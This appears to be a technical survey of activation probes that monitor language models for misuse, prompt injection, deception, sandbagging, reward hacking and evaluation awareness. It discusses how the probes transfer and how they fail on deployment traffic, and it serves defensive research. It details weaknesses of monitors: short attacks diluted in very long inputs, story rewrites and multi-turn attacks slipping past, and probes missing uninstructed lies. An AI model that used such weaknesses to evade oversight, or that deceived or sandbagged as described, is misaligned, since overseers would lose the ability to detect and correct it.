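AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, but the probe caught twice as large a share of one as of the other. Training on either one also helps the probe catch requests from the other. When Fomin held out both at once, the share of harmful requests the probe caught fell from 71% to 45%. If deployment could bring a kind of attack that no training dataset covers, 45% is the better estimate.

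A result on one model is weak evidence about another. The probe that caught 98.9% of InjecAgent examples on Llama 3.1 8B caught none on Qwen 3.5 2B. On Llama 3.3 70B, it caught 28.7% at layer 50 and 64.8% at layer 79. The best threshold also varied, from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

McKenzie and colleagues and Fomin report almost the same AUROC on unfamiliar data, about 0.91, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because one is a mean and the other is pooled. The two papers seem to disagree because McKenzie and colleagues compare this result with other monitors, while Fomin compares it with the 0.996 from cross-validation. Both results suggest that a probe for a property of the text often keeps much of its ability to rank cases but has mediocre recall at a strict threshold. Such a probe can still be useful. With thresholds that each flagged 3% of harmless prompts, Fomin's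 probe caught 60% of indirect prompt injections, compared with 27% for Llama Guard, a text classifier from Meta. Llama Guard was much better on direct harmful requests, catching 97% compared with the probe's 64%.

### Deception across datasets

Probes for deception transfer less reliably. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, like the Canberra example. They reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading.

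Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released later that year, is a harder test. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest answers, all written by the models under test. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Lies* that probes trained on instruction pairs were close to chance on most of these datasets, at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. The benchmark's own probe, which reads layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUROC of 0.12. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe in the same way at layer 40 and got an AUROC of 0.936. A team that used this dataset to choose the layer would therefore report a good detector, but without it the team might choose a layer where the probe usually scores honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Even the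 layer-40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies when its threshold was set on ordinary answers.

The 0.936 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nearly all the lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge, while few of the honest answers are, so checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues also scored the dataset with 1,000 random directions in the activations, and the top 2.5% scored above 0.926. The difference in wording presumably affects so much of the activation vector that a random direction can separate the two groups well, with the lies scoring either higher or lower than the honest answers. This may be why moving to another layer could reverse such a good ranking. Among replies with identical wording, the probe scored 0.779 and the top 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733. Testing random directions takes very little compute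 and shows how surprising a very high or very low cell in the matrix is.

Al Zami and colleagues trained probes for Llama on each of six datasets, five from Liars' Bench plus the instruction pairs, and tested each probe on all six. Probes averaged 0.983 on their own dataset and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 cross-dataset scores were below 0.5. Training on five datasets together and testing on the sixth raised the cross-dataset average to 0.850.

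Probes did worse on smaller models in a 2026 replication, which used three of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets (role-play, insider trading and sandbagging) and five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one dataset, and the average AUROC across the 30 transfer tests was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play ranked sandbagging examples backwards on every model, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. This doesn't refute the original result, because the replication used different training data and much smaller models, and those models read answers that the 70B model had written.

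The lowest of these scores, 0.157, was for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play using a later layer of the same model. It scored 0.606 on sandbagging, and 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets. They chose that layer because it had transferred best between datasets in earlier work, so their choice wasn't blind either.

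Yoo and Skapars then asked whether the role-play data contained a better direction that ordinary training had missed. They split the role-play activations into principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. They used labelled examples from the target dataset to select 8 to 15 components that helped, then trained on role-play with only those. The AUROC on sandbagging rose to 0.832, and the lower of the two insider-trading scores rose to 0.929. So the model had a usable direction, but the role-play labels weren't enough to identify it. When a language model chose the components from their descriptions, without seeing any target data, the scores were 0.662 and 0.881.

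*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on statements from one of five domains (definitions, facts, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the other four. They scored about 0.55, little better than chance, on two other kinds of lie. In the first, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the second, the prompt asked for dishonesty, so a true statement counted as the lie. Probes trained on this second kind tended to rank ordinary false statements as more truthful than true ones, scoring about 0.28. But a probe trained on all five domains and both kinds of lie did well on all of them.

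That last result is encouraging about what the model represents, but the probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie, so the result doesn't show that the probe would catch a new kind. The closest figure from a held-out test is the 0.850 from Al Zami and colleagues.

Ying and colleagues also looked for a way to predict transfer from two probes' weights, w_A and w_B. Their measure is

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

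where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the plain angle between the weight vectors. Unfortunately, the second probe needs labelled data from the target, so the measure can explain a failure but can't predict one on unlabelled traffic.

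More varied training data seems to be the most dependable remedy. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, performed close to chance on other datasets. Ying and colleagues report that training on more than 40 datasets made that paper's probes much more robust.

A team could also use a separate probe for each kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over a baseline, while the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit, because the researchers matched probes to kinds of deception after seeing the results. The team would need to know which kinds to expect.

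### Text the model wrote and text it only read

Many training sets are off-policy, meaning that people or other models wrote the text and the probed model only reads it. This is convenient because the same dataset works for every model. But a model reading someone else's lie isn't itself lying, so its activations may lack the state the probe is supposed to detect. Off-policy text also differs in style and length from what the model writes, and a probe may come to rely on that style.

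Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues measured the effect in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). Their off-policy data came from DolusChat, a set of 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. For the on-policy data, they had Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompts, and a judge model checked those answers.

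A probe trained on off-policy answers did well on other off-policy answers. But on answers the 8-billion-parameter model had written itself, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones when the threshold was low enough to catch nearly all the lies. Training on the model's own answers largely solved this for the 70-billion-parameter model, as long as the recall target was no higher than 90%. However, the 70-billion-parameter model's on-policy probe did badly on the off-policy answers in DolusChat, so on-policy training helped mainly because it matched the data the probe would run on. A monitor should therefore be trained on the model's own output, since it will run on that output in deployment.

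Changing the dataset also raised false positives. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on MASK, a dataset of prompts that pressure a model to lie, and tested them on DolusChat. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, the probes flagged more than 30% of truthful answers on Qwen models. The probes transferred better on Llama models.

On-policy training doesn't help if the model lies for a different reason in training than in use. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on lies they had instructed the model to tell and on lies it told without being instructed to. They checked whether the probes scored each lie above a truthful answer to the same prompt. The probes almost always did so for instructed lies but were at or near chance for uninstructed ones, whether the training text was on-policy or off-policy. The sample of uninstructed lies was small, but the result is worrying for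 monitoring because few users instruct a model to deceive them.

Probes may work better when trained on spontaneous lies than on instructed ones, which seems worth the extra effort of collecting them. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, but probes trained on instructed deception did less well at detecting spontaneous deception. Probes trained to tell fabrication from omission in instructed answers were no better than chance on spontaneous ones.

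Two other results favour on-policy text more modestly. Al Zami and colleagues replaced the instruction pairs with 3,285 of Llama's own answers, and the mean AUROC on five Liars' Bench datasets rose by 0.100. The answers also came from more varied prompts, so the gain may not be entirely due to Llama having written them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) concerns language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their score rose from 0.244 to 0.274, where 0 is chance, when the probed model's own reasoning replaced web text in part of the training data.

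### Asking the model to classify the input first

A team can also try to improve transfer by changing what the model does just before the probe reads it. In October 2026, David and Fomin tested this on three open models with 13 benchmarks of attacks and ordinary chat. As in the earlier work on typos, the probe read the end of a temporary text added after the user's message, but here the researchers varied its wording. One version told the model to begin its reply with "Input is" and a class, either malicious or benign. Another used the classes A and B instead, without explaining them.

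They held out each dataset in turn and ranked its malicious prompts against one shared pool of harmless ones. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, for the nine datasets with malicious prompts.

| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify the grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
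| Classify the length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels performed within two points of the real ones. The gains were largest on datasets where the probe had been weakest. On Llama, asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised the AUROC on HarmBench from 81 to 91 points. Probes that pool over many tokens also improved in 110 of the 120 combinations of probe, model, layer and added text.

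The A/B result rules out the explanation that the probe reads the model's answer to a leading question about harm. The added text didn't mention harm, so the information that separates the prompts must have come from the prompts themselves. On Gemma, David and Fomin found that the added text aligned the malicious directions from different datasets. A direction learned with one dataset held out had an AUROC on that dataset of 0.74 without the added text and 0.93 with it.

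But a direction shared by many datasets may not represent harmfulness. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks and injections, which often look strange, while the harmless ones are mostly ordinary chat. A probe that detects unusual requests could therefore transfer well between all these datasets, and asking the model to classify the input might make the difference between unusual and ordinary requests more prominent too. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness.

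The meaning of the labels may matter at strict thresholds. Naming the real classes improved recall at a 1% false positive rate more than A and B did, though David and Fomin describe this measurement as noisy. Harmless look-alikes like those Kale and Vishwanath used would be a better test. If the added text helped the probe separate them from real attacks, strangeness alone would be a less likely explanation for the gain.

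## Testing the probe on deployment traffic

Unlike a held-out dataset, whose examples someone chose to collect, deployment traffic contains whatever users and agents produce. Labelling it is slow, so a team should first learn what it can from unlabelled traffic.

### Checks that need no labels

A team can start by logging the probe's score for a random sample of conversations, along with each conversation's length, language, number of turns and product. It can then group the conversations by each of these properties and compare the median and the top 1% of scores in each group with those of the harmless controlled prompts. Suppose a misuse probe's threshold flags 1% of harmless controlled prompts, but on traffic it flags 0.8% of conversations under 1,000 tokens and 12% of those over 100,000. Either long conversations contain much more misuse, or the score rises with length for some other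 reason.

Editing the conversations can help determine which it is, though the scores alone can't. The team takes some short conversations, adds harmless material such as code from a public repository, and scores them again. The request is unchanged, so a probe for harmful requests should give much the same score. Translating the conversation similarly tests whether language affects the score. As with the typos, these edits test a probe of the text more cleanly than a probe of the model's state.

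Finding no difference between traffic and controlled prompts is only weak evidence that the probe works on traffic. When misuse is rare, a working probe should give nearly all traffic low scores, but so would a probe that misses every attack.

Counting flags has a similar limitation. If π is the base rate, R the recall and f the false positive rate, then

flag rate = πR + (1 − π)f

A flag rate of 0.5% could come from a perfect probe on traffic with 0.5% positives, or from a probe that raises no false alarms but catches only a quarter of the positives on traffic with 2% positives. But false alarms can't outnumber flags, so the false positive rate f is at most the flag rate divided by 1 − π, where π is the fraction of traffic that is positive. When positives are rare, this upper bound is almost exactly the flag rate. The bound loosens as positives become more common, and is twice the flag rate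 if half of an agent's runs involve reward hacking.

Anthropic has published counts of this kind from production. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe that reads every layer scores all traffic. When its score crosses a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

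final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The team ran the system on production traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real queries without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all queries, compared with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025.

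The paper presents 0.05% as a low false positive rate, but it is the share of all queries that were flagged, and the paper reports no labels for the flagged queries. Since nearly all queries are presumably harmless, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, which is a strong result even without labels. The flag rate doesn't measure recall, since a system that flagged nothing would have an even lower one. The team's evidence on recall comes from people who tried to break the system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

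The same paper shows that a threshold can produce different refusal rates on two sources of real conversations. The team set an earlier classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but the classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic. A probe can also flag some kinds of harmless requests more often than its overall rate suggests. When the probe and the dedicated classifiers were each set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

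Reading the highest-scoring conversations shows what kind of text raises the score. If most of the top fifty come from students doing security coursework, the training data probably had too few harmless requests of that kind. Reading can also reveal errors in existing labels. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe from Reflection AI that scores agents' conversations passage by passage. The probe flagged 0.80% of passages in entirely harmless conversations, but 21.0% of the passages labelled harmless in conversations with some harmful content. When the researchers read those flagged passages, many appeared to be harmful.

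To keep the probe's scores from influencing the readers' judgments (criterion contamination), the team should hide the scores and mix in some low-scoring conversations. Even then, reading the fifty highest-scoring conversations shows little about the flags just above the threshold and nothing about the positives the probe missed, so the team needs a labelled sample to estimate precision and recall.

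### Short attacks in very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues tested misuse probes on inputs much longer than the training prompts. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns.

The team designed its data to include some of the changes that deployment brings. The ordinary harmless prompts for training included traffic from one Google product, while those for validation and testing came from another. None of the ordinary harmless prompts in the validation set were coding requests, but all of those in the test set were. This matters because the team used the validation set to choose the thresholds.

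To make long harmless inputs, the team took real coding requests, had Gemini name related public repositories, and added the code from those repositories before or after each request. These inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team made long attacks in much the same way from a separate set of harmful requests, placing each request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. It discarded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because their requests also appeared in the short training data.

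A single weighted error summarised performance across the test sets:

weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on one set and wᵢ is its weight. The weight was 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. One extra percentage point of false alarms on an ordinary set therefore raised the weighted error as much as ten extra points of missed attacks on an attack set. The team chose each probe's threshold to minimise this error on the validation data, which contained only short prompts, and kept that threshold for testing.

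The table gives the main results as percentages, with a prompted language model in the last row for comparison.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum after training | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
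| Probe trained to use 20 maxima | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 |
| Attention probe, rolling windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

The averaged linear probe seemed adequate on short attacks but missed almost all the long ones. It also flagged only 0.5% of harmless long inputs, so a team that only counted flags would have thought it was working well.

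The weighted error also obscures the attention probe's failure on long attacks. The probe misses seven out of eight of them, yet its weighted error was 3.53%, slightly lower than the 3.71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model. Someone choosing between the two by weighted error would have picked the probe.

### Why averages miss attacks and maxima raise false alarms

As the earlier example showed, averaging can hide a short attack even in a 1,000-token conversation, and these inputs were about 900 times as long. Suppose a harmful request has 60 tokens that score 3 each, all other tokens score −2, and the threshold is 0. Over 900,000 tokens, the request raises the average only from −2 to −1.9997. Ordinary differences between two codebases would change the average far more.

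An attention probe gives relevant tokens more weight, which helps up to a point. Let each harmful token have a relevance 8 higher than the others, so its weight is e⁸, or about 2,981 times theirs. In a 100-token prompt, the harmful tokens get nearly all the weight and the score is almost 3. In the long input, they compete with 899,940 other tokens and their share of the weight is

60 × 2,981 / (60 × 2,981 + 899,940) ≈ 17%

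The score is then 0.17 × 3 − 0.83 × 2, or about −1.2, and the probe misses the attack. Training on short prompts does little to increase the difference in relevance, because a difference of 8 is already more than enough for those prompts.

Taking the maximum avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely as inputs get longer. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens are normally distributed with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. About 1 token in 32,000 would then cross a threshold of 2, which is four standard deviations above the mean. A harmless input of 900,000 tokens would contain about 28 such tokens and would almost always set off the probe.

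The team could raise the threshold, but it would need long inputs to find out how far. A higher threshold would also miss some weaker attacks in short prompts. The probes that used maxima varied a lot in how many long harmless inputs they flagged. One flagged 7.8%, while the version with 20 maxima flagged 82.1%.

### Repairs for long inputs and their costs

A compromise is to average over a short window and take the maximum over all windows. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments uses windows of ten tokens. If token j has value vⱼ and attention weight αⱼ, the score of the window ending at token t is

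window score = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, for j from t − 9 to t

and the highest window score becomes the score of the whole input.

In the example, averaging ten independent tokens cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.32. A threshold of 2 is then more than twelve standard deviations above the harmless mean, so chance crossings are extremely unlikely even in 900,000 tokens. Windows inside the harmful request still average about 3. Averaging removes less noise in real text because neighbouring tokens resemble each other, but it still helps. The windowed probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs, although its training data contained no long inputs.

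Anthropic's production probe uses a similar remedy. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average its token scores over 16 tokens, so that one stray high score isn't enough to flag a whole exchange. Each training exchange has a single label, yet a harmful exchange usually begins harmlessly, and an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for giving that opening a low score. They therefore changed the loss to weight each position by the exponential of its averaged score, which concentrates training on the positions with the highest scores. Either change alone reduced the share of successful attacks on a set of recorded jailbreaks, and the two together reduced it most.

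Training on long inputs is the more direct fix. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe missed only 1.3% of long attacks when trained this way. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory and the system has to keep moving them in and out. A developer that trains a probe once might accept that cost, but one that retrains its probes for every new model, or tries thousands of designs, would probably prefer windows.

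The remaining option is to pass uncertain cases to a language model. The probe classifies a case when its score falls below a low threshold or above a high one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the cases in between. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone. A version of this cascade that cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything still did better than Flash alone. The margins of error are wide, and the researchers chose the thresholds that did best on the test data, which somewhat favours the cascade.

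A cascade can't correct a probe's confident errors. In the example above, the averaging probe scores a long attack at −1.9997, almost the same as harmless code, so the cascade would never pass the attack to the second monitor. The probe therefore has to handle length reasonably well before a cascade can help. The second monitor can also do worse on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones.

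These repairs deal with length, but other changes in the data still caused many errors. The windowed probe missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The linear probe with the moving average missed only 5.4% of the multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

The long inputs were also simpler than much real traffic. Each had one request and a lot of code, so an attack's harmful tokens were all in one place, which suits a ten-token window. In a long agent run, a harmful purpose may become clear only from several steps together. The multi-turn results suggest that windows do worse on such cases, but the training set had only 41 multi-turn attacks, so a shortage of examples could be part of the reason.

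### Adding deployment traffic to the training data

Reflection AI trained its probe on long agent runs from the start. The probe takes activations from one layer of the company's Beam model and feeds them to a small recurrent network, which updates a running summary of the conversation at every token. Of the 52,387 training conversations, 27,994 came from deployment data. Another 17,212 came from a synthetic campaign in which one language model tried to get another to misuse its tools. Outside vendors supplied the rest.

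In parts of the campaign the tools were real programs, and in others a language model made up their output. Alfano and colleagues could therefore train one probe on simulated tools and another on real ones, then compare them on the same test conversations. They did the same for conversations generated by different models, and for direct requests versus attempts to get round the model's defences.

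They measured performance by a partial AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%. If A is the area under the curve up to that point, the score is

score = ½ × [1 + (A − 0.005) / (0.1 − 0.005)]

so that guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Dividing A by 0.1 gives the average recall over those false positive rates.

| Training condition → test condition | Probe trained on the test condition | Probe trained on the other condition |
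|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools → real tools | 0.903 | 0.892 |
| Real tools → simulated tools | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 conversations → Beam conversations | 0.926 | 0.897 |
| Beam conversations → DeepSeek V4.1 conversations | 0.919 | 0.926 |
| Direct requests → adversarial requests | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| Adversarial requests → direct requests | 0.935 | 0.934 |

Using simulated tools reduced the probes' performance little or not at all, which is useful because such tools are much easier to set up. The largest drop came from training on another model's conversations, which lowered the score from 0.926 to 0.897 and average recall from 86% to 80%. All the probes read Beam's activations, so the difference must come from what the text contained. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a monitor should be trained on text written by the model it will monitor.

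The gap between the campaign and everything else was much bigger. A probe trained only on the campaign scored 0.937 on new campaign conversations and 0.698 on deployment and vendor conversations. Replacing part of the training data with deployment and vendor conversations raised the score on those sources to 0.836, while the campaign score fell only to 0.930. Average recall rose from 43% to 69%. The two training sets were about the same size, so the improvement came from the change in data sources rather than from more data.

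The test conversations were new but came from the same sources as the added training data, so it is reasonable to expect a similar gain on next month's traffic from the same products. The result is weaker evidence about a new product with different users, and Alfano and colleagues leave open whether the gain would transfer to other deployed systems.

The final probe's false-alarm rate depended heavily on where the conversations came from. The team chose the probe's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. On test data, it flagged 2.5% of harmless conversations from the campaign and 6.9% from deployment. On SWE-chat, an outside collection of coding sessions with real users, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless sessions. A false-alarm rate therefore means little without a description of the conversations used to measure it.

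One of the language models the team tested as a monitor flagged none of those 3,217 sessions, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate is 0.12%, more than twice the flag rate of Anthropic's production system. Tens of thousands of harmless conversations are needed to show that a monitor's false positive rate is as low as that flag rate.

A language model produced the labels. It divided each conversation into passages and answered a series of policy questions about each one, exploring more than one answer when an answer was uncertain. A passage got a label only if every outcome agreed. Only 86 of the 65,648 passages in the deployment test data went unlabelled, but the manual reading suggests that many of the model's labels were wrong where the probe's flag contradicted them.

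The probe's 93.1% detection rate therefore measures how often it flags passages that this judge labeled harmful. The best of three language models used as monitors caught 72.7%, but unlike the probe, these models hadn't learned from a million of the judge's decisions. On CyberSecEval, a benchmark with labels from another source, all three scored between 0.877 and 0.893 at low false positive rates, above the probe's 0.867. Part of the probe's lead on the main test may come from having learned the judge's labeling patterns. But CyberSecEval's isolated requests look quite unlike the long runs that the probe learned from, which could explain the reversal just as well.

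The size of the labelled unit also affects which probe scores higher. In one comparison, a probe trained with a label for each passage scored 0.900 at finding harmful requests within conversations, while one trained with a single label per conversation scored 0.641. The second probe was slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. A developer that wants to stop an agent at the harmful step needs a test that scores passages, because choosing by the conversation-level result would give it the wrong probe.

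### Reading suspicion of testing in real conversations

No judge can label whether a model privately suspects it is being tested, so researchers have looked for other signs that a readout of this state works. The most extensive attempt uses natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built each autoencoder from two copies of a language model. The first receives an activation vector h and writes a short description of it. The second receives only that description and produces a vector ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², so a description is judged by how well the second copy can rebuild the activation from it. The autoencoders in the paper recover 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true, and they contain false claims about the text at a substantial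 rate. Claims about the text's general theme are more reliable than claims about specific details.

To measure suspicion of testing, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's responses in each conversation and generated a description for each token. A grading model classified each description by whether it indicated awareness of a test. If any of the 50 did, they counted the whole conversation as showing awareness.

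Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports higher rates on two coding evaluations than in real use. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. It was below 1% in claude.ai conversations from users who had allowed training on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also flagged 2 of 50 internal transcripts from the coding tool Claude Code, and took this 4% as a rough noise level. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

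We would expect this result if the descriptions reveal suspicion, but also if they only reveal that a text looks like a benchmark. Evaluations and real conversations differ in format, and Devbunova's probe separated them almost perfectly by format alone. One of the descriptions counted as aware reads "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognise that format without drawing any conclusion about its situation. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the tool may have detected their topic.

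The researchers designed the grader to ignore descriptions that only mention a task's format or subject, and its classifications matched their judgement on 97% of 186 descriptions. This shows that the grader classifies descriptions correctly, but not that the descriptions are right about the model. The researchers also included real traffic that Anthropic's systems had flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts, which resembles the unpleasant scenarios in safety tests. The rate of reported suspicion was low there too, so disturbing subject matter alone doesn't seem to produce reports of suspicion.

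The two rates also cannot be treated as recall and a false positive rate, because a model can suspect a test during a real conversation or take a test without suspecting anything. The correct rate of suspicion is unknown for both tests and real conversations.

The size of the difference depends on an arbitrary choice as well. If each token has an independent chance p of producing an aware description, the chance that at least one of n tokens does so is

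1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 50 tokens, a rate of 4% corresponds to p = 0.08%, and a rate of 26% to p = 0.6%. With 500 tokens, the same values of p would give rates of 34% and 95%. Sampling also misses brief suspicions in long responses. In a scenario that tests whether the model resorts to blackmail, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion, because 50 tokens are a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. Checking every token would take a lot of compute, since each description takes about 500 tokens to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

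They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise. The rewriting also turned exam questions into casual messages, so either the added realism or the change in format could explain the drops. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations where they tried both.

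A more precise comparison would keep the format constant. Researchers could take real requests, add a sign of testing to half of them, such as a directory named after a benchmark, and record whether the model's behaviour changes. If the descriptions track suspicion, they should mention it more often in conversations where the sign changed the model's behaviour than in those where it didn't.

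## Scoring the probe against what the model did

To measure a probe's precision and recall on deployment traffic, a team has to label what the model did in a sample of conversations and compare the labels with the probe's scores. A purely random sample is inefficient because positives are usually rare. If 0.66% of conversations are positive, 1,500 random ones will contain about ten positives, too few to estimate recall. Labelling only the flagged conversations gives a good estimate of precision but none of recall. Sampling conversations from each band of probe scores avoids both problems.

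### Sampling every score band

1. Freeze the probe, its pooling method, its threshold and the version of the model it reads. If the team adjusts any of these after seeing the labels, it needs a new sample to test the result.
2. Score a large random sample of traffic and divide it into bands by score, with everything above the threshold in the top band.
3. Draw conversations at random from every band, including the lowest.
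4. Label each conversation using a criterion behaviour that suits the state. The evidence can be an action (the agent edited a test file), an outcome (its code fails tests it couldn't see) or the model's answers to one question in repeated fresh conversations. Mix the bands together and hide the scores from the labellers.
5. Have a second labeller repeat part of the work, and measure how well the two agree.
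6. Multiply each band's share of positives by the number of conversations in the band, and add up the results.
7. Score the same conversations with a text-only baseline, set to flag as much traffic as the probe does.

In an invented example, a team's probe for reward hacking catches 95% of positives and flags 1% of negatives on controlled prompts, half of which are positive. The team then scores 1,000,000 conversations with a coding assistant and labels 500 from each of three score bands.

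| Band | Conversations | Positives among 500 labelled | Estimated positives in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 10,000 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 10 | 1,800 |
| Low | 900,000 | 1 | 1,800 |

The estimated total is 6,600 positives. Precision is 3,000/10,000, or 30%, and recall is 3,000/6,600, or 45%. Without the weighting, recall would come out as 150/161, or 93%, which is wrong because each labelled conversation in the high band represents 20 conversations, while each one in the low band represents 1,800.

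On the controlled prompts, precision was 99%. Most of the fall to 30% is due to rarity. With a base rate π of 0.66%, a recall R of 95% and a false positive rate f of 1%, a probe that worked exactly as well as before would have

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f) = 0.00627 / (0.00627 + 0.00993) ≈ 39%

Only the last nine points reflect worse performance. Recall doesn't depend on the base rate, so its fall from 95% to 45% is a failure of transfer.

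Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this. Flagging the middle band as well would raise recall to 73%, but the false positive rate would be 9.6%, and fewer than 5% of the 100,000 flagged conversations would be positive. On controlled prompts, the probe caught 95% of positives at a false positive rate of 1%, so it must be less reliable at ranking positives above negatives on deployment traffic.

The estimate is weakest in the low band, where it depends on a single positive conversation in a sample of 500. The exact 95% interval for that rate is 0.005% to 1.1%, or about 46 to 10,000 of the band's 900,000 conversations. Even if the other two estimates were exactly right, recall could be anywhere from about 20% to 62%.

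Labelling equal numbers from each band is therefore not the best use of the effort. To estimate the total number of positives as precisely as possible, the number of labels n in each band should be proportional to

n ∝ N√(p(1 − p))

where N is the size of the band and p its share of positives. In the example, this would put about 120 of the 1,500 labels in the high band, 330 in the middle and 1,050 in the low band. A team doesn't know p in advance, but a small pilot sample gives a rough idea. With 5,000 labels in the low band and 10 positives among them, the range for recall would narrow to between 37% and 53%.

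The team could also use a second, text-based monitor to split the low band, and label more of the conversations it flags as suspicious. The weighted estimate stays valid as long as every conversation had a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

The same weights apply to the text-only baseline. If the baseline flags the one positive in the low band, that counts as 1,800 positives caught, so a single conversation could decide the comparison between the two monitors. Using both monitors' scores to define the bands makes the comparison more stable.

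### Falsehood probes on agents that sabotage

*Telling FIBS* (2026), by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, is the published study closest to this procedure. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the assistant states something it has good reason to think false. In most of the transcripts, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Nearly all the text came from people or from models other than the ones the researchers probed.

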